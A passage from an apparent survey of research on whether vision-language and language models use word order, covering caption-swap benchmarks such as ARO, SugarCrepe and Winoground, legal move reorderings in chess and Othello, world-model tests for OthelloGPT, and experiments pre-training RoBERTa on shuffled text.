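The shuffled captions usually read badly, so a model can reject them without looking at the picture. A high score on the order tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model connects word order with an image.

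A low score doesn't show that a model ignores order either. FLAVA's 4.8% is far below chance, so it must systematically score some reordered captions higher than the original. A model that ignored order completely would give all five captions the same score, and its result would depend on how the program handles ties. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) warns that if a benchmark lists the correct caption first, a model whose parameters are all zero could score 100%.

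Wu and colleagues then looked at the items that text-only models got wrong, about 15% of the attribute task. NegCLIP's accuracy fell from 74.9% on all items to 61.7% on these, while CLIP trained further without swapped captions fell only from 63.2% to 60.4%. NegCLIP's advantage shrank from almost 12 points to about one, which suggests that it had mostly learned which captions sound plausible. BLIP stayed at about 88%, so implausible wrong captions don't explain its success on attributes.

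### Newer tests with more natural captions

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. They built a benchmark with more natural wrong captions, which ChatGPT wrote and people checked. They then balanced the data using two models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. For each pair of rating differences between the correct and wrong captions, they kept equally many items with the opposite differences. After this, each rating model picked the correct caption only about 50% of the time. They left out full shuffles because these are very unlikely to produce fluent sentences.

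The 17 CLIP models still scored only 50% to 75% on captions with swapped objects or attributes, while people scored at least 99%. NegCLIP's advantage over a CLIP model given ordinary further training fell from about 26 points on swaps made with the older rules to 4.5 points on the new swaps.

Even these captions contain clues to the correct answer. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without images. After further training on COCO captions, it averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. The balancing had removed the clues that the two rating models used, but not those available to other models. This casts more doubt on high scores than on CLIP's low ones, because CLIP failed even where the text contained clues.

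Some researchers still treat gains on the older order tasks as evidence of sensitivity to word order. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a 21.9% gain over CLIP on ARO's order tasks, but an average gain of only 8.3% on SugarCrepe. At least some of the larger gain may come from rejecting badly formed captions.

Winoground, a benchmark of 400 items, avoids reordered inputs that are unlike a model's training data. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption describes one of the images. A text-only model picks the same caption for both images, so it never gets both right, while random choices would get both right 25% of the time.

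The usual score is stricter still, because each caption must also score higher with its own image than with the other. Suppose the first image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while the second image scores 0.24 with its own caption and 0.22 with the other. Each image scores higher with its own caption, but the item fails because the first image scores higher than the second with both captions, including the second image's own (0.28 against 0.24).

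In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) remove what each image has in common with the average of the two captions. They prove that this doesn't change which caption each image is matched to, and that every item with both images matched correctly then passes the full test. One CLIP model's score rose from 9% to 31%. In the other 69% of items, at least one image was matched to the wrong caption. Five CLIP and SigLIP models (SigLIP is a similar design) scored 28% to 37%, not far above the 25% expected from random choices.

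*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) instead compares the total score of the correct pairing with that of the swapped pairing. In the example, the correct pairing wins by 0.54 to 0.50. If one caption gets a fixed bonus because it sounds more natural, the bonus appears in both totals and cancels out. Random guessing gives 50% on this measure, a SigLIP model got 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 91.4%. On the stricter measure, GPT-4.1 got 69.75% and people got 85.5%. The pairing measure also helps the model by building in the fact that each caption belongs to a different image. Still, GPT-4.1 clearly used order to match text with images, so the bag-of-words description doesn't apply to all vision–language models.

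### How much of the original finding survives

The retrieval result still holds, since it shows that those datasets seldom require word order. The finding that CLIP is weak at matching rearranged captions with images also holds, but the claim that its encoders themselves ignore such arrangements does not hold up.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used artificial scenes with captions that sound equally natural, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP picked the correct caption 50% to 58% of the time. Yet linear probes identified an object's colour or other attribute with at least 99% accuracy from the text vector and at least 95% from the image vector.

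Chance is too weak a baseline for those probe scores. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 85% on text and 66% on images. CLIP's higher scores suggest that its vectors do contain the links. A single linear transformation of the text vectors, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, raised matching accuracy to 94–97%. CLIP's encoders were unchanged, so most of the failure came from how CLIP compared their vectors.

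The scoring method matters for other models too. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023), BLIP's ordinary similarity score identified 73.8% of SugarCrepe's swaps. The probability BLIP assigned to the caption given the image identified 91.0%, and an estimate of the caption's probability without the image identified 77.1%. The image therefore improved BLIP's score, though much of that score was available from the text alone.

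Models can also fail on complex captions for reasons other than having to combine the parts. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) compares whole captions with separate statements about each object, attribute and relation. Having to combine the parts explained only some of the decline on longer captions. Models also got worse at recognising each kind of part when the caption contained more parts of that kind.

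### What each control rules out

Retraining a model on shuffled sequences makes shuffled test inputs resemble its training data. But the retrained model's score shows whether the data require order, and the original model may rely on order even if they don't. Retraining also requires a full training run, which is rarely feasible for a large language model. Retraining only a probe, as in the DNA experiment, takes little compute, but the shuffled sequences are still unlike the training data of the model that produces the representations.

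Shuffling can be compared with an edit that makes the text equally improbable but keeps the order. Suppose shuffling lowers accuracy by 20 points and misspelling some words lowers it by 14. If both kinds of strangeness do the same damage, only the remaining 6 points come from losing the order. This comparison helps rule out a general reaction to odd text, but misspellings change the bag, and a model may handle them better than broken grammar. Inserting random words into reasoning traces has the same limitation.

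Rewordings that keep a caption's meaning are a useful version of this control for models trained on swapped captions. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that such training makes models oversensitive, so they often fail to recognise a reworded caption that is still correct. Without these rewordings in the test, a model that rejects almost any edited caption could appear to understand order.

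Graded disruption compares small reorderings with larger ones. Small changes keep the input closer to the training data, so if swapping two neighbouring words in a readable sentence already changes the answer, extreme strangeness can't be the reason. But disorder and strangeness usually increase together, so a smooth decline in accuracy could reflect either sensitivity to order or unfamiliar input. Some reorderings help separate the two. If the original is "The lawyer saved the author", then "The author saved the lawyer" is fluent but changes who saved whom, while "saved the lawyer the author" is awkward and leaves the roles unclear. A larger change in the model's output for the awkward version would point to strangeness. This control needs many versions of each item, and someone has to check how each version changes the meaning.

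Researchers can match inputs by probability, keeping only pairs in which the model assigns the original and reordered versions about the same probability. This rules out a simple preference for probable text, but it can discard most of the data and leave an unusual sample. CLIP doesn't assign probabilities to text, so this method can't be applied to it directly, and matching with another model's probabilities is less reliable, as SugarCrepe showed. Matching can also hide a model's use of order. A model may assign "the cheese ate the mouse" a low probability precisely because it uses word order to represent who ate whom, and the selection would remove that sentence.

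One can instead keep all items and subtract part of the caption's log-probability without the image from its log-probability with the image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* found that subtracting more lowered scores on ARO, where implausible captions are usually wrong, but could improve them on more balanced benchmarks such as SugarCrepe.

Some tests, such as Winoground, use pairs in which both orders are natural and each is correct in one case and wrong in another. A model can't score high on these pairs through a fixed preference for one order, so they are the clearest test of whether it can use order. However, they take work to find or write, and they cover only content that has two natural orders, so they can't show how often order matters in ordinary text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that Winoground is too small for firm conclusions about particular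 kinds of relation, and that some items also require common sense or knowledge of the world.

Researchers can use only reorderings that follow the rules of the domain, for example by keeping every move in a game legal or by swapping only steps of a procedure that don't depend on one another. Any change in the model's output then can't be a reaction to an impossible input, although a legal order may still be very rare in the training data. The rules also limit what can move, so a model may pass only because the permitted changes were small. Researchers have to know the rules, check that the correct answer stays the same or recalculate it, and sample the legal orders without accidentally favouring some of them.

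## Legal reorderings in board games

The rules of a board game determine whether each move in a reordered game is legal and whether the final position is the same as the original one, so a short program can check both by replaying the moves. With a reordered sentence, it can be hard to decide whether it is acceptable and still means the same thing.

A common chess opening begins e4, e5, Nf3, Nc6, Bb5. White moves a pawn to e4, a knight to f3 and a bishop to b5, while Black moves a pawn to e5 and a knight to c6. These five moves have 120 possible orders. White has to make the first, third and fifth moves, which leaves 3! × 2! = 12. The bishop can't get out until the pawn has moved, so e4 has to come before Bb5, which rules out half of these. The remaining six orders are all legal and put the same pieces on the same squares.

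A model that tracks the board should therefore allow the same next moves after any of the six legal orders, while a model that has only learned familiar move orders may not. Shuffling all the moves at random would produce an illegal order 95% of the time.

### Sampling legal orders

A program can easily check every order of five moves. Ten moves already have 3.6 million orders, though, and longer games have far too many to list. One way to sample legal orders of a chess game is to make small exchanges:

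1. Start with the original moves and record the state they lead to.
2. Pick two moves by the same player at random and exchange them.
3. Replay the whole sequence. If every move is legal and the final state is the same, keep the new order. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat this many times and record the current order at regular intervals, even if the latest exchange failed.

The procedure proposes each exchange as often as its reverse, so in the long run it visits every reachable order equally often.

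Small changes to the procedure can bias the sample. For example, a program might record an order only when an exchange succeeds. In the chess example, White's original order (e4, Nf3, Bb5) allows two exchanges of White's moves, while the other two White orders allow one each. The program would record White's original order 43% of the time instead of 33%. Stopping too early also favours orders close to the original.

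A search that swaps two moves at a time may never reach some legal orders. Swapping two White moves may be legal only after two Black moves are swapped, but that swap may itself be illegal until the White moves have been swapped. Swapping several moves at once can help. The search can also pass through legal orders that end in other states and record only the orders that end in the required one.

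Keeping only games with many legal orders can also bias a test. The test will contain mostly quiet openings, because a recapture or an escape from check can rarely be played at another point in the sequence.

### What counts as the same state

Two chess positions can look identical but allow different moves. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions, therefore defines the state as the position of each piece, plus the side to move, castling rights, possible en passant captures and two move counters.

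Reordering a game's moves can change which moves are legal next, even when every piece ends up on the same square. En passant in chess is an example. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn can capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. After a3, e5, Nc3, e4, d4, Black can capture the d4 pawn en passant. If White's first and last moves trade places, giving d4, e5, Nc3, e4, a3, the pieces are on the same squares but Black can no longer make that capture.

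Castling rights are lost permanently once the king or the rook moves, even if the piece returns to its original square. If each move names its start and target squares, reordering the same moves can't change these rights, because they depend only on whether any move started or ended on those pieces' home squares. They matter when comparing sequences with different moves. For example, moving the king out and back forfeits the right to castle, but moving a knight out and back doesn't affect it.

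One of the counters records how many moves by either player have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because a long stretch without a capture or pawn move allows a draw. In the opening above, the original order leaves this counter at 3, but it ends at 1 if Black plays Nc6 before e5. Of the five other legal orders, only e4, e5, Bb5, Nc6, Nf3 also leaves it at 3.

Even these two orders differ in their history. If Black's knight now returns to b8 and White's bishop to f1, the original game repeats the position that followed Nf3, but in the other game the position is new. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so the two games could eventually have different results. Walker and Lyons leave this history out of their definition.

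Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tried to save computing time by sharing results between move orders that reach the same state. Most apparent matches disappeared when castling rights, en passant, the move counter and repetition all had to match. Sharing avoided only 0.02% of network evaluations in 1,000-step searches and 0.18% in 10,000-step searches. The network had random weights, so sensible play might produce more matches. A test of legal next moves usually needs to match only the pieces' positions, the side to move, castling rights and en passant.

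Two sequences can also reach the same state with different moves. White's bishop can reach b5 through e2 or d3, so e4, e5, Be2, Nc6, Bb5 and e4, e5, Bd3, Nc6, Bb5 end in the same state. These sequences are a same-state pair, but they are not reorderings of each other. If a model treats them differently, it may be reacting to the different bishop move rather than to order.

### Why order matters more in Othello

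In chess, a move usually changes only the square a piece leaves and the square it enters. If a short sequence contains no captures, the bag of moves is often enough to work out where every piece stands.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Discs never leave the board, so the bag of moves determines which squares are occupied, but the colours can depend on the order of the moves.

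Othello starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. After f5, d6, c3, f4, the disc on d5 is white and the one on e4 is black. Swapping White's two moves gives f5, f4, c3, d6, which is also legal and fills the same squares, but leaves d5 black and e4 white. Some reorderings don't change the final board. For example, f5, f6, e6 and e6, f6, f5 lead to the same position.

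Two Othello sequences that reach the same board must contain the same moves, because each occupied square outside the starting four corresponds to exactly one move. Sequences with the same moves can reach different boards, as the example with d5 and e4 shows, but a random sample of games will rarely contain such a pair. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) points out that a model could then appear to recognise boards just by checking whether two sequences contain the same moves. To prevent this, it uses 210 legal openings that all contain the same ten moves, so only order can distinguish the boards.

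Those 210 openings are about one in 17,000 of the possible orders of the ten moves. An Othello move is recorded only as a square, and either player may be able to play there, so an exchange procedure for Othello should consider all pairs of moves, not just those by the same player.

The replay program also has to use exactly the right rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on variants of the game, including one in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Some sequences are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards.

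### Why the next move is too weak a test

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict the next move from the moves so far, without showing it a board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million random legal games and another on championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

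Li and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. For the version trained on random games, the best small neural-network probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, the model's predicted moves changed in line with the altered board. This is good evidence that the model used information about the board.

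Legal predictions alone are much weaker evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all states.

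The differences between boards appear only in longer continuations. If column 1 has room for two more discs on one board but only one on another, playing there once is legal on both, but playing there twice is legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards that share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal 29-move continuations.

A model whose next-move predictions are exactly right after every possible legal sequence must also get all longer continuations right, but a model that is almost perfect on average can still get them badly wrong. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had to write out the chess position after a list of moves. Its answers became less accurate as games got longer, while the probability of a legal next move stayed near one.

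### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. They assume that the game or other domain has a finite number of states and that the current state and the next move determine the next state. Their compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. Their distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows after two sequences that reach different states differ where they should.

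A language model gives nearly every move some probability, so the tests need a cutoff. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 0.01. Let L(s) be the set of continuations a model allows after sequence s. If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, the compression test requires

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

In practice, the test samples 30 continuations from the model after s₁ and checks whether the model also allows them after s₂. The pair scores 1 if the model allows all 30, and 0 otherwise.

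The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that separate two states. These are legal from one state but not from the other, and become so only at their last move. In the Connect-4 example, playing in column 1 twice is such a continuation. Let B be the true set of these continuations and B̂ the corresponding set according to the model. Let D be all the continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and D̂ those that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

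recall = |B ∩ D̂| / |B| and precision = |B̂ ∩ D| / |B̂|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. A model that gives every column the same probability passes the compression test, because it allows the same continuations after every sequence. But its recall is 0, because it never distinguishes two states.

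In the simplified Connect-4, the legal continuations depend only on how many discs each column contains, so a model could pass both tests perfectly by counting the moves in each column, without using their order. The distinction test can show that a model uses order only if it includes pairs of games that contain the same moves in different orders and reach different final states. Most pairs of random Othello games contain different moves, so a model can distinguish many of them just by which moves they contain.

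### Results for Othello and taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two versions of OthelloGPT and to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists a start, a destination and a series of directions such as north or east. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

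| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Taxi, routes with simulated traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

All three taxi models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. But even the model trained on random walks failed the compression test for half the states. That model scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, so the disagreements appeared only at later turns.

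For Othello, the compression test also tests legal reordering, because two sequences that reach the same board always contain the same moves. The model trained on championship games almost always responded differently to two orders that led to the same board, while the model trained on random games nearly always treated them alike. The taxi results are harder to interpret as evidence about order because the paired routes could contain different directions.

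A score of 0% exaggerates how differently the championship model treated the two orders, because a pair fails if even one move crosses the 0.01 cutoff anywhere in 30 long continuations. But Vafa and colleagues also found a large difference between models in an experiment that doesn't use the cutoff to decide what counts as an error. They had the models play whole games and replaced some of their moves with random legal ones. With 10% of moves replaced, the championship model produced a fully legal game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. With 10% of turns replaced, the taxi model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 8% of the time, while the one trained on random walks almost always did.

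Random games cover more unusual positions, which may well be part of why models trained on them learned the rules better, but those models also had far more training data. The random Othello set had 20 million training games, while the championship set had only about 112,000. Similarly, there were 91 million random walks but only 2.9 million shortest routes.

### Legal chess games that cause illegal predictions

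In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for legal move sequences after which a model makes an illegal move. They trained 24 chess models with the GPT-2 architecture, varying the training games, the amount of data and the training method. A program then played White against each model from 1,000 different openings. On each turn, it played the legal move after which the model gave the most probability to a single illegal reply.

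Every model sometimes broke the rules. A model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. A model trained the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did so in about 38%. On their ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger datasets had predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

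Random games didn't have the advantage in chess that they seemed to have in Othello. Within each type of data, training on more games reliably reduced the number of failures, which makes dataset size a more plausible explanation for at least part of the Othello result. However, each chess model started from openings in its own training data, so the model trained on human games began in more orderly positions.

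Balogh and Jelasity then started the Lichess model from random legal openings. With 10, 20 and 30 random moves per player, its failure rate rose from about 38% to 67%, 79% and 86%. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, it rose from 11% to 24%, 36% and 50%. The longer openings also gave the model more moves to track, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

These results matter for reordering tests because a legal order can still be unlike anything in the training data. In the opening at the start of this section, players usually reach the final position through e4, e5, Nf3, Nc6, Bb5, but seldom through e4, e5, Bb5, Nc6, Nf3. If a model trained on human games does worse after the second order, the reason may be that this order is rarer in its training data. Using only orders that occur regularly in the training games would reduce this problem but also limit the test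 to well-known openings.

Walker and Lyons found a similar gap when they trained models to report the full chess state after every move. Their largest models, with 35 to 43 million parameters, got the entire state right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on human games. On random legal games of the same lengths, accuracy fell to between 96.60% and 99.03%. Random games that ran to their natural end were longer, and the best model got only about 80% of their states right.

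At the smallest sizes, recurrent models did much better than transformers, as they had with running products of group elements. But all these models had the correct board state as a training target, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model trained only to predict moves would learn to track the board.

A model can also contain accurate information about the board without using it to choose a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from the last layer of their models, then had a program play moves meant to make the probe wrong. In 81% of the cases where this led the Lichess model to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board the probe read. By contrast, when Li and colleagues changed the board information in OthelloGPT, its predictions changed. But they intervened from earlier layers onward, and information in the last layer may come too late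 to affect the choice of move.

### What illegal moves do inside OthelloGPT

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how an illegal move affects OthelloGPT's activations. They used a version trained on random legal games. For each test position, they replaced only the latest move with an illegal one. The new move placed a disc on an occupied square, trapped none of the opponent's discs, or was legal only for the other player.

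A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although the model was never trained to label moves as legal or illegal. Another probe identified which rule a move had broken with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Cao and colleagues also found a signal that didn't require training a probe on labeled examples. They measured how much the activations changed from one game move to the next and compared this with the usual change at that point in legal games. Around an illegal move, the change tended to become unusually small. A score based on this drop ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 76% when the illegal move trapped no discs. The signal is weak for single moves, since 37% of legal moves scored above the best cutoff.

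Illegal moves are a problem for tests that shuffle whole games. A shuffled Othello game can't place a disc on an occupied square, because each square still occurs only once, but it will almost certainly contain moves that trap no discs, the violations that the distance score detected best. Any change in a model's activations after a shuffle may therefore come partly from illegal moves. A classifier could even learn to separate original games from shuffled ones by detecting illegal moves alone.

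Recognising an illegal move can require information about order, since the same move may be legal or illegal depending on the moves before it. A strong reaction to an illegal shuffle may therefore be evidence that the model uses order. But it doesn't show that the model distinguishes between two legal orders, and it can't show whether the model tracks the board correctly after the first illegal move, because the rules no longer define the board position.

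A better test would compare each illegal shuffle with legal reorderings that shift the same moves about as far. If the activations change much more after the illegal shuffle, illegality probably explains much of the difference. Legal reorderings that lead to a different board can show whether the model uses order to track the game. Cao and colleagues replaced individual moves rather than shuffling games, so their experiment gives a strong reason to use these controls but doesn't show how large the effect of illegality would be in a full shuffle.

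### Telling players apart without order

A model may not need order to identify who is playing a game. Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *JSON-Bag*, tested how well simple counts can do this. They recorded every state of a game as structured text, split it into items such as "player 1 has two wood", and counted how often each item occurred over the whole game. The resulting bag doesn't record the order of the states.

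The researchers used six tabletop games and five computer players. One player chose moves at random, one looked a single step ahead, and three used versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations before choosing a move. Each player played each game 500 times against copies of itself, and half of these plays served as training data. Random forests trained on the bags were then tested on identifying the player, with 20% accuracy expected from guessing. The table compares them with random forests trained on features the researchers had designed for each game.

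| Game | Bag of items | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Connect4 | 86.8% | 56.0% |
| 7 Wonders | 78.5% | 73.1% |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Dots and boxes | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Can't Stop | 54.8% | 53.3% |

In most games, the remaining errors came mainly from confusing the three tree-search players with one another. In Dots and boxes, one tree-search player was indistinguishable from the player that looked one step ahead, probably because they played so similarly. In 200 games between them, each won about half.

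Even much cruder counts can identify players. In Dominion, a random forest given only the frequencies of individual characters in the text did so 96.9% of the time. Someone who saw only that score might assume the classifier had learned something about each player's strategy over time.

The bag still contains some information about order, however. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a card that a player holds from the start occurs in more states than one the player picks up later. This effect is particularly strong in Connect4 because pieces never move. If a game has 20 moves and the record contains the state after each one, a piece placed on move 5 occurs in 16 states, while one placed on move 15 occurs in six. The counts alone can reveal when each piece was placed, so playing the moves in a different order would change the bag, even though shuffling the recorded states would not.

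A stricter baseline would count only the moves or only the items in the final state. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't train a classifier that used the order of the states, so their results show that a classifier can be fairly accurate using such counts, but not how much accuracy order would add.

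## What shuffled sentences show about language models

The first large experiments on word order in language models simply shuffled the words, because no program can check a reordered sentence as reliably as a reordered chess opening. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers drew quite different conclusions from such experiments.

### Shuffled test sentences

In 2020, Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence per test example and found that classifiers kept most of their correct predictions on five of six GLUE tasks. How impressive this is depends on the baseline. The two possible answers were equally common, so a classifier that guessed would still be right half the time. They therefore converted p, the percentage of answers still correct after a shuffle, to a sensitivity score:

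s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

The score is 0 if shuffling doesn't lower accuracy and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. It was 0.21 for deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and 0.32 to 0.34 for judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and recognising paraphrases (MRPC and QQP). For deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE), it was 0.49, so shuffling removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

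Pham and colleagues also examined what the classifiers used instead of order. On tasks with two sentences, some attention heads matched similar words across the sentences, regardless of their positions. In film reviews, the polarity of one salient word was often enough to predict the label. They estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction by hiding it and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. On four of the six tasks, the contributions hardly changed after a shuffle. However, this analysis included only examples that the classifier got right in all five shuffled versions, so it left out the cases where order mattered most.

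The researchers concluded that many GLUE tasks don't require a model to understand sentence structure. Extra training that made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order still improved its results on most of the tasks. But all these classifiers had been trained on ordinary text before they were given shuffled sentences, so the experiment couldn't show whether they needed ordinary word order to learn.

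### Pre-training on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the text used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training. RoBERTa learns at this stage by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They pre-trained it on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia articles, with the words in every sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled examples of a task. These examples and the test sentences were in normal order.

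For comparison, they pre-trained the same network on ordinary text and on words drawn at random according to their frequencies. The random text doesn't show which words tend to occur in the same sentence. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, next to the share of correct answers that stayed correct when Pham and colleagues shuffled the input at test time.

| Task | Correct answers surviving a test-time shuffle | Pre-trained on ordinary text | Pre-trained on shuffled sentences | Pre-trained on word frequencies |
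|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 89.4% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 66.9% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 89.1% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 91.3% | about 91% | 85.6% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 73.6% | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| MNLI | not tested | 86.1% | 82.6% | 71.9% |
| PAWS | not tested | 94.5% | 89.7% | 58.6% |

Pre-training on shuffled text lowered the average score by 3.3 points, while pre-training on word frequencies alone lowered it by 18. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled runs of up to four words instead of single words, the score fell by only 1.3 points. A network with no pre-training averaged about 67% after fine-tuning, compared with 89% for the normal model, so shuffled text provided more than four-fifths of the benefit of pre-training. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training works mostly because it teaches a model which words occur together, and that grammar contributes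 much less than many researchers had assumed.

The fine-tuned models can still use word order. The sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words but may differ in meaning, like "trains from Paris to Lyon" and "trains from Lyon to Paris". A RoBERTa model without position encodings, which can't detect order, scored only 57% on PAWS. The model with shuffled pre-training scored almost 90%, so it must have learned to use order during fine-tuning.

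To find out which tasks depend on word order, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, while keeping the test sentences in normal order. Accuracy dropped only slightly on QQP and QNLI. It dropped most on RTE, PAWS and CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The damage from shuffled pre-training was much easier to see without fine-tuning. In one test of choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb, the normal model was correct 91% of the time and the model pre-trained on shuffled sentences 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

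Trained probes made the difference look smaller. Probes that predicted which word depends on which were 80% accurate on the normal model and 69% on the shuffled one. They reached 74% on the model that had seen only word frequencies, though its training text contained no grammar. Much of that accuracy must therefore come from what the probes learned during their own training.

### Where the shuffled models got their order

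The model without position encodings was pre-trained on ordinary text, yet after fine-tuning it averaged about 14 points less than the model pre-trained on shuffled sentences. This is puzzling because position encodings should be of little use if shuffling removes all information about order.

RoBERTa's training partly explains why removing position encodings does more harm than shuffling words. The network learns to predict hidden words, each replaced by the same placeholder. Without position encodings, it can't tell the placeholders apart, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them. With position encodings, it can at least learn that words close together probably come from the same sentence, even if the words within each sentence are shuffled. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues found that shuffling words across the whole input did more harm than shuffling within sentences,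 but much less than removing the position encodings.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models and found further clues to order in the shuffled text. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together.

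Short sentences also keep some of their original adjacent word pairs by accident when shuffled. If no word may stay in its place, "she likes tea" can only become "likes tea she" or "tea she likes", and each keeps one of the two original pairs.

Shuffling the tokens after splitting removes the clue from long words, but another remains because short and long sentences use some words at different rates. Suppose a model reads one sentence at a time. Half of the sentences have four words, and 10% of those words are "thanks". The other half have 20 words, and 1% of those are "thanks". A hidden word in position 3 could belong to either kind of sentence, so it is "thanks" 5.5% of the time. A hidden word in position 15 must belong to a long sentence, so it is "thanks" 1% of the time. Shuffling each sentence doesn't change these percentages, so the position still helps to predict the word.

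To test this explanation, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small versions of RoBERTa on randomly drawn words. The position encodings showed no regular pattern of similarity when all sentences drew on the same word frequencies, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences drew on different frequencies. This is good evidence that the leak exists. However, the leak reveals only a rough link between words and positions, not which of two words originally came first, and the experiment doesn't show how much the leak contributed to the shuffled models' high scores.

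Ravishankar and colleagues also trained probes to decide which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. The probes were about 80% to 82% accurate on the normal model's vectors, 65% to 72% on the shuffled model's and 50% to 53% on those of the model without position encodings. The shuffled model therefore preserves considerable information about word order. However, the test sentences were in normal order and the word positions were part of the input, so the results don't show that the model has learned which order is natural.

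### Tasks that need word order

The strongest part of the reply to Sinha and colleagues concerns the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on WinoGrande and on tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for CommitmentBank, ReCoRD and MultiRC, and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Ordinary text | Shuffled sentences | Word frequencies |
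|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name after reading an article | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
| Winograd schemas | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| CommitmentBank | Judge whether a speaker believes a statement | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 |
| WinoGrande | Resolve harder references of a similar kind | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
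| Words in Context | Judge whether a word has the same meaning twice | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| COPA | Choose a likely cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| MultiRC | Find all correct answers about a text | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 |

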